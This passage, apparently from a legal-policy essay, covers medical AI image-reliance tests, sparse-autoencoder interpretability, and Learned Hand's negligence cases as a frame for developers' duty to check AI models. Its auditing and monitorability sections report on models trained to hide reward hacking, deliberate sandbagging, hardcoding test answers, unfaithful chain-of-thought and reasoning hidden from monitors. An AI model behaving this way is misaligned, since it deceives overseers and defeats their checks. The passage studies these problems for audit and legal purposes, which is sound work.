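B-Clean also removes good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by luck on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image, so its score on them is not a fair measure of its ability. Asadi and colleagues accept that the method supports only comparisons among the models used in the cleaning.

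The cleaned scores are some evidence that GPT-5.1 used the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its earlier answers, it would have scored zero on the remaining questions. It scored 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and 41.1% on the medical benchmark, and random variation between runs is unlikely to explain that much. On the microscopy questions it did slightly worse than random guessing among five options, so the text may have led it to wrong answers even when it had the image.

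### A bad exam or a model that does not look

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the Stanford results damning and treated them as a judgment on the models themselves. Asadi and colleagues are more careful, writing, "We do not claim that models never use images". They argue that current benchmarks often cannot distinguish a model that uses the image from one that infers the answer without it. A model's explanation does not reveal whether it used the image either, since models justified their answers just as fluently when they had no image.

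The input-removal test directly measures the risk that a model will invent findings when an image is missing, but it is only indirect evidence that a model ignores an image it has received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so researchers have to use its behaviour without the image as a proxy.

The test prompts also push models to answer. Gu and colleagues told models to reply with only the number and content of an option, and Asadi and colleagues told them to select exactly one answer on the multiple-choice benchmarks. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much such instructions can matter. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often its models still tried to answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such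 as a single whole number, and 54% of the time when it did not. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, tried about 34% of the time with either kind of prompt.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why training lets this happen. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. If the loss is simply the average prediction error, the best model that ignores images does worse than the best model overall by

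loss(ignoring images) − loss(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the image always determines the answer to "Is there a polyp?" If the answer is yes for half of the training examples, using the image reduces the loss by one bit per question. If the answer is yes for 95% of them, using the image reduces the loss by only 0.29 bits, so training does much less to make the model use it. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with the image missing, so they don't train the model to decline to answer such questions.

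### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested directly whether such systems use the image. They asked eight systems with public weights 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they also swapped in another patient's X-ray, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. A system that read every X-ray correctly would keep all its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and change all of them when it was reversed.

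| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

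LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, ignored the X-rays and answered yes to everything. Mistral's model changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when the finding changed. The top three models used the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the X-ray changed and the opposite answer became correct. Some of those failures may come from misreading X-rays rather than relying on the text, since a model that misses a faint finding will keep answering no.

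Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model used the image. On 452 questions whose correct answer was always yes, the text-only model scored 91.8%, more than any of the three models that used the X-ray. The input-removal test could also mislead. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it received no image, and when given a photograph of a cat, it usually responded that the image showed no chest. It would do well on a test for mirages, yet 46% of its correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite correct answer.

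How much a model uses an image also depends on its other inputs. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored 83% with an image and its matching text and 67% with the image alone, where chance was 50%. With the same image but swapped text, it scored 18%. GPT-5 could therefore read the images to some extent, but it usually followed the text when the two conflicted. *ModaLens* (2026) reports a similar effect for MedGemma-27B. Swapping the X-ray changed 20.9% of the model's answers without a written report and 4.3% with one. Most replacement X-rays came from the same patient as the original, so many answers should have stayed the same, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions.

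### Results for the models of late 2026

Gu and colleagues tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and Asadi and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so their percentages do not describe the models on sale by the end of 2026. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested nine frontier models on 31 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

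Gurram used 219 medical images in which experts had outlined a lesion or other finding. Software erased the finding and filled the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, it erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the finding alone. The main measure is

ESG = P(denies or refers | finding erased) − P(denies or refers | other tissue erased)

ESG stands for evidence sensitivity gap, and "refers" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that ignores the image has an expected gap of 0, and a perfect model has a gap of 1.

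| Model | Correct when the finding is there | Reports an erased finding | Reports a finding in a healthy image | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |

All nine models had a positive gap, so all of them used the images to some extent. They also reported between 41% and 62% of the findings that the software had erased. That range probably overstates their reliance on the question, because a model that answered from the question alone would have reported findings just as often in the healthy images, which came with the same kind of question. Something left in the edited images must have prompted many of the wrong answers. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images the software had edited, also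 reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of images with erased findings.

The physicians' readings supported the erasures only in colonoscopy, where the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. Results also differed by image type. On the chest X-rays, Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of −0.05, so erasing the finding made the model no more likely to deny the finding than erasing healthy tissue did. That figure is imprecise because there were only 41 such X-rays.

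### Cheap tests and unlimited uses

These tests cost very little to run. Gurram paid $132 to test nine frontier models on 1,115 images each, or about 1.3 cents per image per model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares models' answers when given the real image with their answers when given a blank image, a scrambled image, no image, or a similar-looking image that calls for a different answer. A program can produce the blank and scrambled images without medical knowledge. Swapped and erased images cost more because experts have to label them, and Gurram's results show that someone must also check the edits.

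OpenAI's test of missing charts makes it harder for a competitor to argue that the industry does not check for this. It also gave OpenAI notice of a fault in GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a developer with that knowledge has to consider a repair or at least a warning. One possible repair, from Ahmed and colleagues, is to add blank and mismatched images to the training data and teach the model to decline them. In tests on ten smaller models, the models answered between 45% and 88% of such images as if they were valid before this training, and between 3% and 18% after it. The trained models also wrongly declined some valid images. That rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model, so a developer would have to measure it before release.

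A developer can run the missing-image test without knowing how customers will use the model, because a model should flag the absence of any image it needs. It is harder to specify a test of whether the model uses the images it does receive. Unlike the pneumonia model, which has one use and a short list of inputs, a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and no list of forbidden cues. Good results on one task are also weak evidence about its performance on another. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the four systems that used the X-rays changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6%.

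Gu and colleagues want stress tests to be part of the audit before a model's release, but an audit can cover only a sample of medical tasks, and a developer allowed to choose the sample could pick tasks on which its model does well. In deciding what should be tested, a court could reasonably start with the uses that the developer advertises and those it knows to be common among its customers. A hospital that adopts the model for one task, such as reading chest X-rays alongside written reports, can test that task with its own images and reports.

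## Looking inside large language models for the features they use

A company that trains a general-purpose model can change the model's inputs and compare its answers, and because it holds the weights, it can also record every number the network computes on the way to an answer. Those numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, got around this problem in a small language model, a network trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. They found the internal signals that carried a false cue and switched them off.

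### A profession classifier that had learned gender

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their short biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. As in the COVID-19 collections, the data contained no counterexamples that a developer could use for rebalancing. The classifier was a logistic regression fitted to the internal values of a language model, Pythia-70M, averaged over each biography. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

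When tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, the classifier mostly sorted people by gender. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

To see inside it, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal values as a sum of a few parts, which people can interpret more easily. At each point in Pythia-70M, the values for one word form a list of 512 numbers, x, and the autoencoder splits it up as

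x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

- vᵢ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, or *internal feature*. Each autoencoder has 32,768 of them.
- fᵢ(x) is the strength of internal feature i on this word, and is zero for nearly all of them.
- b is a constant, and ε(x) is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Training keeps the remainder small and penalises the sum of the internal features' strengths, so only a few features are active at once. This is meant to make each feature stand for something a person can name. In the biography task, human raters gave the most important features an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

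The repair had five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder for each part of each layer, 19 in all.
2. Estimate each internal feature's effect on the classifier, m(t with fᵢ = 0) − m(t). Here t is a biography and m is the prediction error, so a large positive value means that the classifier does worse without that internal feature. The researchers approximated the effects from gradients, which is much faster than switching off each one in turn.
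3. Keep the internal features with large effects. There were 67.
4. Read each one, by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change when it is off. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
5. Set those 55 to zero and, if necessary, refit the logistic regression on the same biased biographies.

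| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 internal features off, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so the repair removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. Switching off neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced biographies to choose which ones. Because they intervened in the network, their results are stronger evidence than a heat map.

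The method does not require anyone to name the false cue in advance. But Marks and colleagues had put the bias into the data themselves, so they knew about gender when they judged the 67 internal features. A developer who did not suspect gender bias might have kept a feature that responded to words about caring for others, thinking it relevant to nursing.

The repair also depends on the autoencoder having the right features to switch off. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment in a setting where a general-purpose autoencoder might lack some of them. Accuracy for the worst-served group reached 48.6% with the general-purpose autoencoder, compared with 78.8% with one specialised for that kind of text.

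*SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automated benchmark for autoencoders. Its score is

S = (A_repaired − A_original) ÷ (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy and A_balanced comes from a classifier trained on the correct labels. By this formula, the first repair in the table achieved 86% of the possible improvement in profession accuracy. A developer can calculate the score only with balanced test cases, so inspecting the internals did not remove the need to collect counterexamples. It reduced the number needed, since a test set can be much smaller than a training set.

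### Audits of models with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to identify it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective, which means it pursued a high score in training at the expense of what its designers wanted, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only send inputs and read the answers failed to identify them.

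Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted 14 behaviours in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose them. All the main models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 1,000 times the size of Pythia-70M.

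The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
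| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model must use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internal values, but a company that sells a model doesn't have to let outsiders use it in the ways these tools require. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the tools that use varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

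Evidence from inside a model is also of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked out internal features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed to the flaw. The agent missed it because it asked only generic questions about coding. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or a human expert might have done better.

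One of the planted flaws closely resembles a causally illegitimate feature. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else, although a person's employer has no bearing on the quality of their work. The agent rarely found this flaw by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Once the agent had thought of this cue, it could easily test it by comparing the model's treatment of people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

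Planted flaws let researchers measure how often an audit misses something, which they cannot do with natural flaws because nobody has a complete list of them. But the miss rate may not apply to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so a flaw that arose gradually over all of training could be harder to find. In another respect, natural shortcuts may be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to deny them. The choice of training method alone changed the average success rate from 51.3% to 22.2%. The auditing agent also knew there was something to find. A developer whose audit of a new model finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that the model is sound.

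### How much of a model the tools explain

The autoencoders for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the internal values unexplained. Even a small unexplained part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a language model's internal values at one layer are replaced with an autoencoder's version of them, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The estimate is an extrapolation, and newer autoencoders may do better.

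Later work questioned whether autoencoders find a network's real components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the internal features or their patterns of activity were fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A developer therefore cannot show that it understands a model by pointing to internal features with sensible-looking labels.

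*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collects other negative results. When researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start, only about 30% of the internal features reappeared. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built on internal features did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce or wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data, the condition in which shortcuts fail.

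The evidence that the biography repair worked still stands, because Marks and colleagues measured its success on balanced cases. But these results weaken the claim that the 67 internal features were what the classifier actually based its decisions on. Another autoencoder might have produced a different list, so a court that heard such evidence should give more weight to the test after the repair than to the feature labels.

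Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without an autoencoder, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He attributes the apparent disorder in an early image network mainly to flaws in its design and in the tools used to study it. After ordinary design improvements, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer. He calls the argument a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, inspection will require fewer resources, because training the autoencoders is the main obstacle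 to using the biography method on large models. Someone would still have to decide which neurons are legitimate for a given use.

Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand fully how models work. That team now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

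### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes far fewer resources than training autoencoders, and would be enough to identify the cues a model relied on if models always mentioned them. Researchers test whether they do by adding a cue to a question. Suppose a model picks option C, but switches to B when the prompt includes a hint in favour of B. The switch shows that the model relied on the hint, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions this.

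Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described a cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue had influenced it, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Models may be most likely to leave a feature out of their explanations when it helps them, which is also when the omission matters most. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, some of them with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. Shortcuts help on most familiar cases, so a model might fail to mention them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without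 planted hints. One sign is a model answering yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a plausible argument each time.

Newer models can do more without writing anything down. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

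*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

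In a negligence case, a model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence that the model used a feature than that it did not. If a model wrote that it had lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because the patient had asthma, the developer would have good reason to investigate, but reasoning that did not mention asthma would not show that asthma played no part.

### What developers inspect before release

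Frontier developers publish a system card for each major model, reporting on its abilities and risks. Lindsey cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers have also looked at models' internal values. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests. He counted the study among the cases that had influenced his team's change of direction. All of these are questions about a model's general safety, and a hospital could not learn from the answers whether its model detects a collapsed lung by relying on the chest drain.

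Some of this reporting may become industry custom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers measure how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is and report the results with each model. A developer that skipped the measurement would be departing from its industry's advice. The recommendation does not cover the features models use to make particular kinds of decision.

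The available figures cover computing but not staff time. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70M was trained on about 2 billion tokens of text. Marks and colleagues call the amount of computing large, though a developer needs to do this training only once per model. At ten minutes each, reading the 67 internal features would take one person about 11 hours. In *AuditBench*, the agent wrote about 400,000 tokens across all 16 runs on one model with one tool, a small amount for a company that serves millions of users.

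### How far a developer can verify a model's reasons

| Level | What the developer does | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Changes or withholds inputs and compares the answers; runs an automated auditor; reads samples of written reasoning | Whether the model relies on the cues that the tests cover |
| Possible for a named high-stakes use | Collects cases in which suspected cues point to the wrong answer; traces and reads the internal features behind the decision; switches off the bad ones and tests again | Whether known cues, and some unexpected ones, drive that kind of decision |
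| Beyond anyone at present | Identifies every feature that a frontier model uses, in every use, and judges whether each is legitimate | That the model relies on no causally illegitimate feature |

The routine checks use existing methods, and most of the effort goes into deciding what to change. A developer that skipped them would have to explain why.

The work for a named use is less certain. Marks and colleagues demonstrated it on a very small model with two professions and one false cue. Sheshadri and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders for a model 1,000 times larger, but got disappointing results, which makes it hard to argue that a careful developer must use that technique. A court could more safely require a test on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer, and let the developer choose how to find the cues. Inspecting the model's internals would then be one way to meet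 the duty, and a good one when there are too few counterexamples to train on.

A hospital or bank that buys access to a closed model can run the input tests itself, but if they show that the model relies on an illegitimate feature, only the developer can trace that feature inside the model.

After an injury, the court needs to know what the model relied on in that particular case. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report that draws on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as a part of oversight separate from audits before release. If the developer and the hospital have kept the input and the exact version of the model, an expert can change the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes. Without both, the claimant may be unable to prove causation, however poor the original testing was.

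A court could not expect a developer to verify a whole frontier model. But a developer that told customers it had verified the model's reasons in general would be claiming more than current science can support, and a customer who relied on that claim might have a case based on the statement itself.

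## The tugboat cases and the price of an omitted check

A court deciding whether a developer should have run a check can compare the cost of the check with the harm it might have prevented, and hear evidence of what other developers did. American lawyers usually trace both ideas to shipping cases decided by Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

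### Radios that most tugs did not carry

In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts on 8 March had predicted the easterly winds, and four other northbound tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radios aboard were the masters' own sets, which were not working.

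The owners of the coal and the barges sued. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugs' owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its boats with radios, but Hand held the tugs liable. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

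Lawyers remember the case for that passage, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. He found that the industry had no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so he was content to say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. The Second Circuit also found both lost barges unseaworthy, because their pumps had failed in the kind of gale that any coastal barge should expect in March. The trial judge had made each tug and its barge jointly liable for the coal, and each tug liable for half the loss of its barge. A developer and a hospital might share a loss in a similar way if each had skipped a check.

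The narrower ground applies to checks that some developers already run, such as OpenAI's test for missing charts. A developer that left it to individual engineers to run such a check would be in much the same position as the tug owner, who left it to the masters to provide radios.

The case applies less easily to the first version of the sepsis alarm. In 2018 nobody had published a study of how well such alarms worked before treatment began, so a patient suing over the alarm would have had to rely on Hand's broader statement that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them.

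### A barge with nobody aboard

Hand's formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On 4 January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way and the barges drifted downriver. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank with her cargo of flour. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

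The tug interests were at fault for the lines. They argued that the barge's owner, the Conners company, had also been careless, because it had left her unattended. Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He explained that an owner's duty depends on three variables, and wrote it as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability that the barge will break away, and L is the gravity of the injury if it does.

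Hand put no numbers into the formula, and his ruling was narrow. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, it was fair to expect a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. Hand left open whether the same applied at night, and thought custom might settle that.

Hand's division of the loss is a useful guide to applying the formula to a test, because he counted against the owner, Conners, only the loss that the missing precaution would have averted. A bargee on board would not have stopped the barges from breaking away, so Conners recovered in full for the collision damage. But the bargee would have noticed the leak and called for help, so Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

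### An eye disease that affects one young person in 25,000

Barbara Helling first consulted two ophthalmologists in 1959 and later saw them about irritation from her contact lenses. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32. They found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors estimated that she had had the disease for at least ten years.

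In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects 2% to 3% of people over that age but only about one in 25,000 below it. The jury found for the doctors. The Washington Supreme Court reversed that verdict, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and ordered a new trial only to determine damages. It quoted Hand on industries that lag in adopting precautions and stressed that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

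The court considered the cost of testing one patient, whose disease was known by the time of the trial. A doctor deciding beforehand would have had to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case. At an illustrative $10 a test, that is $250,000 per case, compared with $330 to $500 for patients over 40. Saving someone's sight may well be worth $250,000, but the court did not weigh one against the other.

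In *Physicians and Surgeons*, a note in the Washington Law Review, Peizer (1975) argued that the judges had also misunderstood the test. High pressure does not always mean glaucoma, a patient with normal pressure may still have the disease, and the instrument can scratch the eye. Many other tests, including blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms, are just as simple and inexpensive. If doctors had to give all of them to every patient, they would practise more "defensive medicine", ordering tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. AI developers could face the same problem with tests for suspected cues.

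In 1975 the Washington legislature passed a statute meant to nullify *Helling*. It required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". That wording left room for argument, because a profession may possess the skill to give a test that its members do not ordinarily give. A second statute, which the Washington Court of Appeals (2014) quoted alongside the first, requires the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" provider. According to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*, the state's highest court decided in 1983 that the legislature had codified *Helling* rather than overruled it, so a doctor's compliance with custom was still only evidence of prudence.

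*Helling* was an exception to courts' usual deference to doctors. Courts rarely defer to programmers in this way, so an American court could apply Hand's reasoning to AI developers without making an exception.

### Pricing a shortcut check

A test rarely catches every fault, so the formula needs one more term. Omitting a check looks careless if

B < e × P × L

where e is the share of harmful failures that the check would find and lead the developer to prevent. The following figures are illustrative. A check costs $150,000, the chance that the model relies on a harmful shortcut is 4%, and the loss would be $10 million if it did. The expected loss without the check is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000.

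If the $150,000 check prevents half of such failures, it avoids $200,000 of expected loss, and omitting it looks careless. If it prevents only 30%, it avoids $120,000, which is less than it costs, so omitting it looks reasonable. The break-even point is 37.5%. A court that used Hand's formula without the extra term would compare the $150,000 cost with the full expected loss of $400,000 and find the developer careless in both cases.

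The reliability of detection tools therefore helps determine what the law can require. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent found planted flaws in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. If those rates held for a commercial model's shortcuts, and the developer repaired every one it found, chat alone would avoid $142,000 of expected loss and chat with the tool would avoid $232,000. If either audit cost $150,000, a developer could reasonably omit the audit with chat alone but not the one with the tool. A developer that already used chat would avoid only another $90,000 of expected loss by adding the tool, so it would have reason to add the tool only if the tool cost less than that. The rates for natural shortcuts may differ.

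Detecting a shortcut also prevents a failure only if the repair works. If half of the repairs don't work, a check that detects 60% of harmful shortcuts prevents 30% of the failures. False alarms add to the burden. Suppose the check wrongly flags 20% of sound models and each false alarm costs $100,000 to investigate. That adds about $19,000 to the expected cost of the check. A check that prevents 40% of failures avoids $160,000 in expected losses, and the added $19,000 is enough to make it cost more than it saves.

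The 4% is the least certain figure, because nobody has measured how many commercial models rely on a harmful shortcut, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, and even a perfect check would not be worth $150,000. At 10%, a check that prevented only 15% of failures would break even. Published warnings, such as the one from Zech and colleagues about X-ray models, should raise the estimate.

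The loss depends on how often customers use the model. Suppose the $10 million represents 100,000 uses, or an average of $100 of harm per use if the shortcut is there. The check still costs $150,000.

| Uses | Expected loss without the check | Loss avoided if the check prevents 30% | Smallest share the check must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | None is enough |
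| 100,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 | 37.5% |
| 125,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | $4 million | $1.2 million | 3.75% |

A research group with a small pilot could therefore omit a check that a company selling the same model to hundreds of hospitals could not. This difference applies only to checks that a developer runs once per model, such as testing the sepsis alarm on scores from before the first treatment order. If every hospital needs its own $150,000 check, the total cost rises with the number of hospitals, so the size of the market makes no difference.

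The exact figures hardly matter for the least expensive tests. With an expected loss of $400,000, Gurram's $132 test would be worth running if it prevented one failure in 3,000, not counting the doctors' time.

### Harms, victims and juries

The formula requires a monetary value for L, and some harms are hard to value or even to notice. A family may never learn that an alarm should have warned the doctors. If only a tenth of the losses in the example led to successful claims, a company that looked only at its own legal bills would value the more reliable check at $20,000 instead of $200,000 and skip it. This misapplies the formula, since L includes the losses of people who never sue. But a court that estimates L from past claims would make the same error.

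A single total also doesn't show who suffers the loss. A thousand losses of $10,000 count the same as one death valued at $10 million. Two of the published repairs to the skin-lesion model reduced false alarms but caused it to miss more cancers, and a developer who added up the costs might accept that trade-off without consulting patients with cancer. If injuries are valued by lost earnings, the same injury also counts for less when the patient is poor.

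Three of the judges in *Helling* focused more on who should bear the loss than on whether the doctors had been careless. Justice Utter, writing for them, found it illogical for judges without medical training to call the doctors unreasonable. He would still have held them liable, because a simple test could have prevented the harm and the innocent patient should not have to bear the loss. He acknowledged that this came close to strict liability.

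Judges, not juries, applied the reasoning in all three cases. The two shipping cases came under admiralty law, where a judge normally decides the facts, and in *Helling* the appeal judges overrode a jury's verdict. In an ordinary negligence trial, the judge tells jurors to decide whether the defendant used reasonable care and seldom gives them an inequality to apply. The wording of the instructions can matter a good deal. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case that reached the Washington Supreme Court, the trial judge refused to instruct the jury on the rule from *Helling*, and the jury found for the doctors. Lawyers can still argue about costs and probabilities, but jurors may give more weight to how obvious the danger was or whether the company seemed to care.

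### How courts treat written standards

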